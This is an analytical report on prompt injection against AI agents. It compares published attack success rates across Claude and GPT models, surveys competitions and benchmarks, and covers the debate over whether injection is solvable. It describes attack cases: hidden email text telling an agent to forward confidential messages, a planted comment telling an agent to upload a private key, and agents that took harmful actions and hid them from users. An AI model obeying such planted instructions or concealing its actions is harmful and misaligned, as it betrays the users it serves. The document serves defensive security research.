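ASIDE works where somebody knows in advance which text is data. Zverev and colleagues give the example of an email client, in which the contents of emails should always be treated as data. For agents, the division is often less clear. Anthropic describes a user who asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email, apparently from a vendor, contains white text on a white background telling the agent to forward messages that include the word "confidential". The agent must ignore that request but act on the other senders' meeting requests. Both kinds of request come from outsiders through the same channel, so even perfectly labeling the emails as data would not distinguish them.

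The claim about purpose is that an agent has to read untrusted sources to be useful. Schneier and Raghavan compare an agent to a pilot in a military model of decision-making, who repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. Because the agent's observations include untrusted sources, Schneier on Security describes its access to the web as both its competitive advantage and its attack surface. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security made much the same point to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. Eriksen said that a traditional browser only displays a page, whereas an agentic one lets the page shape its behaviour, and that one could even argue prompt injection is "a feature, not a bug".

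The claim about purpose is strong because it doesn't depend on how language models work and would apply to any assistant, including a human one. But human assistants mostly handle strangers' letters safely by using their judgment, so the claim doesn't show that an agent's judgment must remain poor, which is the point in dispute with the capability-deficit view.

Judgment helps less when a harmful instruction looks ordinary. In August 2026, Willison imagined a software package whose instructions say to fetch some model files before running the tests. The program that fetches them is malicious and sends the user's data to an attacker. Greater intelligence would help only if the agent investigated the program before running it. Schneier and Raghavan think such checking involves a tradeoff, since an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. They offer no measurements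 for this claim about today's systems, but an agent that inspected every package before using it would clearly be slower.

### Attackers search for whatever still works

A model can handle nearly all the text it encounters correctly and still be insecure, because an attacker can choose text that triggers its rare errors. Those errors would hardly matter if inputs arrived at random. In their January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan point out that training focuses on the average case, while security depends on extreme outliers.

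On Anthropic's older browser test, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, even without safeguards. Anthropic replaced that test with one that used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers (people who test a system by attacking it). Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that 3.8% of the new attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded when it had no safeguards. The model had not become worse, so the earlier zero was partly a result of weaker attacks. The same could be true of any later zero.

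The best reply is that searching for a working attack takes time and money, so the problem may become small even if nobody fully solves it. On the new test, 17.6% of the attacks that reached the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, so Opus 5 had improved against strong attacks as well as weak ones. If each generation of models makes a working injection several times harder to find, most attackers will eventually turn to easier targets. Much of security already relies on this kind of difficulty. For example, a long random password is safe because guessing it would take too long, even though it is possible in principle.

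A security engineer can calculate how long it will take to guess a random password of a given length, but nobody can yet calculate how long it will take to find a working injection, because nobody knows how many exist or how efficiently a clever attacker can search for them. A developer can only report how long past searches took. The claim about opponents therefore gives good reason to distrust a measured attack success rate of zero, but it doesn't show that the true rate will always stay above some fixed level, since attackers may keep searching forever and find less and less.

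### What OpenAI and Anthropic conceded in 2025

On 22 December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Commentators often cite this remark as an admission that the flaw is structural, but it is less clear which kind of structural flaw OpenAI was admitting to.

OpenAI's statement is mainly a version of the claim about opponents. It compares injection to scams and social engineering on the web, and the sentence before it says that OpenAI expects adversaries to keep adapting. Scams persist because scammers invent new ones and some people always fall for them, not because human minds lack a separate channel for instructions.

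Other passages give the claim about purpose some support. OpenAI says the generality that makes a browser agent useful also broadens the risks, because the agent may encounter hostile instructions in emails, shared documents, calendar invitations or any web page. But OpenAI is describing how many places an attack could come from and how much harm it could do, and doesn't say that acting on such material must mislead the agent.

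The architectural claim gets the least support. OpenAI comes closest to making it when it says that "the nature of prompt injection" makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". It doesn't explain what this nature is, and "challenging" is much weaker than "impossible". The Decoder objected to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams, arguing that scams exploit human weaknesses whereas injection exploits a technical flaw in the architecture of language models. It thought the comparison suggested that agents could acceptably fall for scams because people do too. Eriksen likewise told Nolan that testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic".

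OpenAI also expects the risk to keep falling as it trains against new attacks. That forecast is about how often attacks will do harm, while "fully solved" is about whether any working attack remains, so the two statements are consistent. Someone who holds the capability-deficit view could agree with both. If both are right, the success rate will not reach zero, but it could become negligible or stop falling at some higher level.

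In March 2026, OpenAI advised limiting the harm that successful attacks can do, and compared an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to deceive the worker occasionally, so a separate system caps the refunds. This is close to David C's advice, although OpenAI is far more optimistic about the model's judgment.

Anthropic was also cautious when it announced Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It called injection "far from a solved problem", particularly as models take more actions in the real world, but didn't say that it was unsolvable. The new model and its safeguards had cut the success rate of an adaptive attacker in the browser to about 1%, which Anthropic said "still represents meaningful risk". Anthropic again attributed the difficulty to attackers, whose techniques evolve and force defences to keep up. After success rates fell much lower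 in 2026, it still called prompt injection "a moving target".

### Willison and Schneier since the 2026 results

Simon Willison now thinks prompt injection is harder to carry out than he once did, but his standard for a solution hasn't changed. In March 2026 he was unconvinced by any protection that relied on AI, because AI doesn't behave deterministically. In June, 2,000 people tried to extract a secret by email from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and all 6,000 attempts failed. Willison (2026) accepted that the developers' training "appear[ed] effective" in making attacks much harder. He still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a better attacker might succeed where those 6,000 attempts failed.

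That same week he wrote that the paper by Ye and colleagues confirmed that models cannot distinguish privileged text from untrusted input. His claim goes further than the paper, which measured the confusion in four models and left open whether better training or design could remove it.

In August, Anthropic reported that none of 720 attempted attacks had succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code, its coding agent, with a safeguard called auto mode. Willison, who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents in 2026 on the scale of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, replied that he "would dearly like to be proved wrong" but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month he publicised an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claimed that it worked against Opus 5 in auto mode 80% of the time. In the attack, Claude Code downloaded an archive and then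 ran code that loaded a malicious file from it. Willison first called this a prompt injection, but changed the label to a "confused environment" attack after accepting a reader's correction that the model had never followed a malicious instruction.

The correction shows that an agent that never obeyed a stranger could still harm its user by trusting a file, so even perfect resistance to injection would not make an agent safe. It also means that the attack is weak evidence that models will always obey injections. Willison's recommendation covers both problems. He wants agents to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses they can reach. In June he praised OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for similar reasons, because it limits outgoing network requests and so removes one part of what he calls the lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way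 to communicate outward).

Bruce Schneier's position has varied more. In 2024 he expected that "some AI researcher" would someday work out how to separate data from control, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Reminds LLM Engineers About the Risks of Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities*. In October 2025 he and Raghavan wrote that the problem "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs". Their January 2026 essay called it "an unsolvable problem", but also said that scientists don't know how much of it is inherent in language models and how much comes from training. They said they didn't know whether anyone could build a model that takes commands and untrusted text through the same channel and is immune to prompt injection.

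A month later, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treated injection as only the first of seven stages in an attack. The others include gaining more privileges, spreading to other systems and finally achieving the attacker's goal. On this account, defenders who cannot prevent the injection can still interrupt the later stages.

By July 2026, Schneier wrote in his comment on Opus 5 on Schneier on Security that "we know" prevention is impossible in the general case. The first reader to comment objected that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks, not injections. The reader argued that models that read a single undifferentiated stream of tokens may always be somewhat confusable, but that other architectures seemed possible. Schneier and Raghavan's uncertainty in January is easier to defend than Schneier's certainty in July, because nothing published in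 between had shown how much of the problem is inherent, and the results for Opus 5 had shown that at least some of it was not.

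## How far injection success rates have fallen in recent models

Nearly every published injection success rate for a leading model comes from the company that built it. Anthropic has given the most detail since late 2025, reporting separate results for coding, computer use and browsing, with safeguards off and on. In its July 2026 figures, injection attempts succeeded about a tenth as often against Claude Opus 5 as against Claude Opus 4.8, which is two months older. OpenAI reports an even larger drop on its own tests, but a much smaller one on a benchmark built by outsiders.

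### The published rates

The table below lists the main figures. The Opus 4.5 row comes from Anthropic's November 2025 announcement, and the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 rows come from its system card for Opus 5. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the Opus 4.6 figures from that model's system card. Most of the OpenAI rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but the direct rate for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

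The GPT-6 Sol rows have weaker support. They come from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), and Cross took the indirect injection figure from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's card.

Rates are per attempt unless the last column gives another unit. Where Anthropic reports results with and without thinking, the table shows those with thinking. OpenAI publishes the share of attacks its models resist, so the table shows 100% minus that figure.

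| Model | Date | Surface | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | Browser | Adaptive, automated | 100 | Off / on | 8.0% / 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Coding | Adaptive | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Computer use | Adaptive | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Computer use | Adaptive | 200 | Off / on | 78.6% / 57.1% of scenarios |
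| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Coding | Shade | 200 | Off / on | 7.03% / 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Computer use | Shade | 200 | Off / on | 7.14% / 5.11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Browser | Professional red-teamers | 10 | Off / on | 31.5% / 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1,130 fixed attacks | 15 | Off | 5.5% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Coding | Shade | 200 | Off / on | 0.56% / 0.18% |
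| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Computer use | Shade | 200 | Off / on | 0.54% / 0.25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Browser | Professional red-teamers | 10 | Off / on | 3.70% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1,130 fixed attacks | 15 | Off | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Aug 2026 | Direct attacks | GPT-Red | – | Unspecified | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Aug 2026 | Indirect attacks | GPT-Red | – | Unspecified | 3.77% |
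| GPT-5.6 Sol | Sept 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1,810 fixed attacks | 15 | Unspecified | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | Direct attacks | GPT-Red | – | Unspecified | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | Indirect attacks | GPT-Red | – | Unspecified | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1,810 fixed attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Sol | Autumn 2026 | Direct attacks | Unspecified | – | Unspecified | 0.01% |
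| GPT-6 Sol | Autumn 2026 | Indirect attacks | Unspecified | – | Unspecified | 2.87% |

Anthropic has released newer models since July, including Claude Fable 5.1 in September, so the Opus 5 rows may understate how well its best models now resist injection.

### Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same tests

The best comparison in the table is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, because Anthropic ran both through the same four tests and published the results side by side. Without safeguards, the injection success rate per attempt fell about thirteenfold in coding and in computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface, and eightfold to ninefold in the browser. With thinking turned off, it fell by amounts ranging from about fourfold in the browser to more than fortyfold in coding. Since no safeguards were running, all of these gains came from the model itself.

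In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacks came from Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight to improve its attacks. For the browser tests, Anthropic used 129 scenarios that it keeps out of training, with attacks by professional red-teamers. A program in each scenario checks whether the attack achieved its goal. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model always sees the attack, which makes the test harsher than ordinary browsing, where an agent may never open the page that holds the injection.

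Anthropic trained Shade's coding attacker against an earlier set of models, then used it to test the new ones. An attacker trained against Opus 5 might have done better, so part of the fall in coding injection success rates may only mean that attacks developed against older models work less well on newer ones. In computer use, Anthropic optimised the attacker directly on the test cases and the fall was about as large, which is somewhat reassuring.

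In coding, only about one in 180 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one of Shade's 200 attempts worked in 13 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 23 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they are attacking and risk detection if they keep trying.

In computer use, about 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was between 7% and 8%, about the same as the average rate against Opus 4.8. Anthropic could look for a specific fault there. In coding, about 45 successes were spread over 13 scenarios, so there is no single scenario to investigate.

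### The Gray Swan benchmark

The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark uses recorded attacks instead of an adaptive attacker. Gray Swan built it with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The attacks come from the kind of public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, and the builders kept 1,130 that worked well across several models. In the benchmark's 28 scenarios, the attacker tries to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

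An attacker had a 0.5% chance of success against Opus 4.8 with one attempt and 5.5% within 15. For Opus 5, the figures were 0.2% and 2.0%. This improvement of less than threefold is much smaller than on the adaptive tests, but recorded attacks already seldom worked on Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 2.8% within 15 attempts, and Anthropic gives 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, so three Anthropic models were close together at the top.

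Other companies' models did considerably worse. Meta's Muse Spark was the best of them, with an injection success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards but tested these models through their public services, which may include safeguards, so the difference could only have helped its competitors. Still, the results call for some caution because Anthropic reported them and its own models came first, even though it built the benchmark with others.

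The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol also show why nobody can work out the effect of repeated attempts from the rate for a single one. One attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If 15 attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 38%,

but the measured figure was 20.0%. The successes must therefore cluster in certain scenarios, where an attacker has a good chance, while in others even the fifteenth attempt adds little.

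### Newer models that did worse

Progress has been less steady than Opus 5's results suggest. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8 did worse against injections in coding than Opus 4.7, and that Anthropic acknowledged this in the system card.

The browser test shows larger swings in both directions. According to VentureBeat, attempts without safeguards succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% of the time against Mythos Preview, an early model then closed to the public. In July, Anthropic reported 0.93% for Sonnet 5 and 29.7% for Mythos 5. The rate fell more than fiftyfold between the Sonnet models but rose about fivefold between the Mythos models. The figures come from two cards, but Anthropic probably kept the test unchanged, since both cards describe 129 scenarios with ten attempts each and give the same 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

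When Mythos 5 launched, Anthropic described it as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in resisting attacks on agents. It was nearly the best model on the Gray Swan benchmark and did well against Shade, with attack success rates of 0.45% in coding and 0.82% in computer use. But professional red-teamers succeeded in almost a third of their attempts in the browser, a weakness the benchmark did not reveal.

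### Why the table does not show a trend

Without safeguards, the Opus injection success rates in coding were 0% in February, 7.03% in May and 0.56% in July. In the browser, they were 8.0% in November, 31.5% in May and 3.70% in July. These figures can't be read as one continuous trend, because most of the browser increase between November and May probably came from a harder test. The comparison with Opus 4.7 shows that there was also some decline in the models' resistance to injection.

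In November 2025, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined injection techniques known to work, whereas the later browser figures come from attacks by professional red-teamers. Between the two tests, the success rate rose nearly fourfold for both Opus and Sonnet, with the Sonnet figure going from 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5 to 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6. A harder test is a more likely explanation than both lines of models weakening by about the same amount.

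Developers also drop tests that have become too easy for their models. Anthropic retired an older Gray Swan benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases and the results no longer showed differences between them. OpenAI has dropped two of its own tests, including one on connectors, which link a model to services such as email. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3% of known attacks on the connector test, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol then resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks, but these came from a new and more capable attacker, so its score is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's.

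Replacing tests in this way keeps the published rates high even while models improve, because a developer has little reason to keep reporting a test that no model fails. But when testers collect attacks that succeeded against older models, those models will look bad and their successors will look good. OpenAI says earlier models' low scores on its jailbreak tests are expected because the prompts were designed to break them. The same may be true of injection tests built from attacks on earlier models, including the Gray Swan benchmark. A fall in the success rate on such a test is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how much the model improved.

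Differences between surfaces also make the rates harder to interpret. Mythos 5's rate in the browser was 66 times its rate in coding, and Opus 4.6 went from 0% in coding to 17.8% in computer use. Some of this gap comes from the surface itself, since a web page has more places to hide text and a browser agent can take many kinds of action. But the red-teamers attacked only the browser, and Shade attacked only coding and computer use, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the surface and how much from the attacker.

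Press reports often give rates without making the unit clear. VentureBeat says an attacker hijacked Opus 4.8 in the browser "31.5% of the time", which is the rate per attempt. At least one of ten attempts succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios, or 63%. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 is a rate per scenario. It equals 11 out of 14, and 57.1% equals 8 out of 14, which matches the 14 scenarios in Anthropic's later computer-use tests. If the scenarios stayed the same, Shade or a similar attacker succeeded in 11 of them against Opus 4.6, 7 against Opus 4.8 and 1 against Opus 5. That would be the steadiest decline in any of Anthropic's figures, although the attacker may have changed between system cards.

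### OpenAI's direct and indirect results

OpenAI reports success rates for direct and indirect attacks separately. In a direct attack, a user tries to override the developer's or OpenAI's instructions, so only the indirect rate is relevant to confused deputies. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI rewards for making its other models violate higher-ranked instructions, generates the attacks in both tests. TechRepublic describes one trial in which GPT-Red got an agent running a vending machine in an OpenAI office to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents.

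In OpenAI's tests, direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01% against GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI considers the direct-attack test saturated. Indirect attacks succeeded more often, but their success rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% against Sol to 0.21% against Astra.

But OpenAI also trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so this test partly measures how well Astra has learned to resist one attacker. On the Gray Swan attacks, which came from outside OpenAI, the success rate within 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two reductions aren't strictly comparable, because rates within 15 attempts tend to fall more slowly than rates per attempt. Still, the gap between them is large enough to suggest that some of Astra's gain is specific to GPT-Red.

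There is another reason to doubt that the internal test predicts resistance to other attacks: it ranks GPT-5.6 Sol and the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, in the opposite order from Anthropic's Gray Swan results. In the internal test, GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. In the Gray Swan results, the success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

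OpenAI ran another relevant test as part of its work on unwanted communication between agents. An agent with a browsing task had no internet connection but could find a simulated message board. The board contained instructions to disclose private information, approve illicit access and do other improper things. Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to bring out bad behaviour, so the 52% rate should not be used to estimate Sol's behaviour in ordinary use. But the messages were much like injections, since they were instructions from strangers in material the agent found while working. Sol's rate was nearly fourteen times its rate on the indirect test.

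A single technique can also succeed much more often than the average. TechRepublic reports that one called Fake Chain-of-Thought, which presumably imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against Sol. A rate just under 10% would still be well above Sol's average of 3.77%.

If Cross's second-hand figures are right and come from the same test, Astra's gains do not extend to the other GPT-6 models. Indirect attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time against GPT-6 Sol, only slightly less often than against GPT-5.6 Sol and almost fourteen times as often as against Astra. GPT-6 Luna's rate was 4.20%, up from 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

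### Comparing companies

Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% on the Gray Swan benchmark are not directly comparable, because Anthropic and OpenAI used different versions. Anthropic's had 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's had 1,810 and included some from April. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on Anthropic's version and 27.0% on OpenAI's, so OpenAI's was probably harder.

Sol can serve as a common baseline. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's, and Astra's was a little under a third of Sol's. This comparison favours Opus 5, particularly because Anthropic tested it without safeguards, while OpenAI tested Astra with them. The method is crude because it assumes that harder attacks raise every model's rate in the same proportion.

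Google has published fewer comparable figures. According to VentureBeat, Google's documents for Gemini 3 claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections" and gave improvements relative to earlier models, but no absolute success rates by surface. Anthropic's Gray Swan results include Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that model was at a disadvantage because competition participants had developed attacks against it.

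### How much the safeguards contribute

Anthropic uses scanners, which it calls probes, to inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack on auto mode has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

Anthropic reports results with safeguards off and on, which makes it possible to separate the model's effect from that of the safeguards. In November 2025, the injection success rate in browser use was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards and 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved ones, a more than sevenfold fall. Switching to Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards cut the rate to 7.6%, by a factor of 1.4. Improving the safeguards then cut it to 1.4%, by a factor of 5.4. Making the changes in the other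 order gives almost the same factors. Most of the gain therefore came from improving the safeguards. The old ones had only reduced Opus 4.5's rate from 8.0% to 7.6%.

By July 2026, the model contributed more in coding. The rate was 7.03% for Opus 4.8 without safeguards and 0.18% for Opus 5 with scanners, so the total fall was

7.03 / 0.18 = (7.03 / 0.56) × (0.56 / 0.18) ≈ 12.6 × 3.1 ≈ 39.

The new model cut the success rate by a factor of 12.6, and the scanners cut it by a factor of 3.1. In computer use, the new model cut the rate by about as much, but the scanners only halved Opus 5's rate with thinking on. With thinking off, the rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when the scanners were on, which is one more successful attempt out of 2,800. Anthropic attributes the difference to noise.

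In the browser, nearly all the protection still came from the safeguards. Auto mode cut Opus 4.8's rate from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in about 1,290 attempts, and Mythos 5's from 29.7% to zero. Opus 5 also scored zero with auto mode, but so did a model about eight times as easy to hijack, so the result is evidence about auto mode and only very weak evidence about Opus 5's judgment.

The absence of any successes in 1,290 attempts is also less certain evidence than it looks. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.2% would produce the same result about one time in thirteen. Anthropic does not say whether the red-teamers had a chance to tune their attacks against auto mode, and an attacker who could might find a way past it.

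Better safeguards can lower injection success rates without any change to the model. VentureBeat reports that the success rate against Opus 4.8 in the browser was 0.5% with the safeguards Anthropic tested in May and 0.08% with auto mode in July. Meta's LlamaFirewall also lowered the rate without a better model. It combines a classifier that looks for injections with a program that checks whether an agent's actions still fit its task. VentureBeat reports that it reduced the success rate on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks, from 17.6% to 1.75%.

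Not everyone who uses the models has these protections. Anthropic says that its Cowork product always runs with at least the scanners. But VentureBeat points out that developers who build their own agents through Anthropic's API receive the model without the browser safeguards. Unless they add their own, their risk depends almost entirely on which model they choose. In Anthropic's browser test, the injection success rate without safeguards ranged from 0.93% for Sonnet 5 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

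## Whether capability or targeted training explains the fall

Claude Opus 5 resists injections much better than Opus 4.8. Opus 5 is probably more capable in general, and Anthropic has probably had more time to train it against this particular attack. Either difference could have lowered the success rate, and the same is true for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors.

If general capability explains most of the fall, resistance should improve with each generation, regardless of who builds the model. It should extend to attack surfaces and tricks that weren't used in training, and cheaper models should also become more resistant as they become more capable. If targeted training explains most of the fall, resistance should depend on how much effort the developer puts into that training. Equally capable models could then differ widely, and a new version could lose resistance that an earlier one had.

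Both explanations fit the capability-deficit view, on which models act as confused deputies because of either weak judgment or too little training. But Shadwell and Spânu remark that models have become less vulnerable as they have become smarter, which suggests that ability matters in its own right. If training mainly teaches models to recognise familiar attacks, as Ye and colleagues suspect, attack success rates may stop falling once developers run out of new attacks to train on, which would favour the structural view.

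### The Gray Swan competition

One way to separate the explanations is to test many models on the same scenarios and see whether the more capable ones resist attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues did this in a three-week public competition on Gray Swan's platform, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

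Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and let the attacker write part of the text the agent would read. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. The attacker's goal is to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to make the agent take, which is more than most real attackers would know. They did not know which model they were attacking, and the organisers asked for safeguards to be off.

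In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply for concealment.

The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Claude and GPT models generally had lower rates than the others. The final results cover 37 scenarios, after the organisers excluded four from a trial round. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Across all models, 4.82% of attempts succeeded in tool calling, 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding.

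Successful attacks accumulated almost in proportion to attempts, and Gray Swan reports no sign of a plateau, even for the more robust models. Participants made 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 12,000 against Opus 4.5, a difference that would have distorted the comparison of success rates if successful attacks had come mostly early or mostly late.

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether capability predicted resistance by comparing attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. Attacks succeeded somewhat less often against models with higher scores (*r* = −0.31), but a correlation at least this strong would appear about three times in ten if there were no relationship (*p* = 0.3). GPQA scores seem to account for only about 10% of the variation in success rates between models (*r*² ≈ 0.10).

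Attacks succeeded at quite different rates against some models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability.

The Claude models fit the capability explanation better. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, so the success rate fell as capability rose. Since one company trained all three, differences in training may matter less here than in comparisons between companies. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was likewise more capable and harder to attack than Nova 1 Premier.

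However, part of Opus 4.5's lead came from failing to hide what it had done. When the Claude models took the harmful action, Haiku's replies passed the concealment check 41.9% of the time, Sonnet's 37.1% and Opus's 23.7%. Dividing the attack success rates by these figures implies that the models took the harmful action in about 3.1%, 2.7% and 2.1% of attempts, though this is approximate because nine scenarios used only one of the two checks. The order stays the same, but by this estimate Haiku is only about one and a half times as likely as Opus to take the harmful action. Haiku also had thinking on, while the other two had it off. The order did not hold in Anthropic's later browser test, where the smaller Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5.

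### Attacks that beat the strongest model

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them against all 13 models and two others. The 44 of these that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten weak models seldom worked on strong ones. None of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5 and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5, although they succeeded 25–64% of the time against more vulnerable models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 fell in between, working 1–5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and more than 10% of the time on every other model.

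Attacks that got past Opus 4.5 usually worked on the other models as well. This is evidence against one simple version of the training explanation, in which each developer merely taught its models to recognise a different list of attacks. If that were the case, an attack missing from Anthropic's list should often have been on another developer's. The models seem to differ mainly in how much they resist, with the strong ones resisting most of what the weak ones resist, plus other attacks. Greater ability could produce this pattern, but so could more thorough training against the same publicly known tricks.

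Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. One template, which presented the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. But the high transfer rates could have other causes. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to use against another. The attacks on Opus 4.5 also came from only about a third of the scenarios, and every model may have been easy to fool in those.

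The replay also included Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against it, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But 344 of the attacks were in the set because they had succeeded against the older model, so the true improvement was probably smaller.

### The earlier ART competition

Gray Swan had found a similarly weak relationship a year earlier. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) competition, which ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 of the attempts succeeded. Unlike the later competition, ART mixed injections with attacks by the user. Injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%, so the overall attack success rate against a model depended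 partly on which kind of attack participants chose.

The paper reports that more capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but that comparisons between individual models showed no consistent pattern. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack.

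Gray Swan built the ART benchmark from the successful attacks. Most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Anthropic's later models came close to a perfect score, but general ability also rose greatly in that time, so the improvement alone is not enough to tell whether capability or targeted training explains it.

### When a more capable model obeys more often

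*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on longer tasks in October 2026. The agent fixed bugs, set up software or organised files in an isolated computer environment where it could run any shell command. The researchers planted instructions in material the agent might read, such as a comment in a script telling it to upload a private access key. They paired each of 40 tasks with every compatible attack from a set of 56, which gave 26,220 runs without defences.

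They measured the attacks' success in two ways. A language model read the record of each run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions, even if the agent never finished what the attacker wanted. A program checked for concrete results, such as an altered file. The table shows both rates for some of the models, along with how often each model completed the user's task without an attack.

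| Model | Completed the task, no attack | Obeyed the injection, according to the judge | Concrete result found by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.5% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.5% | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.5% | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
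| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |

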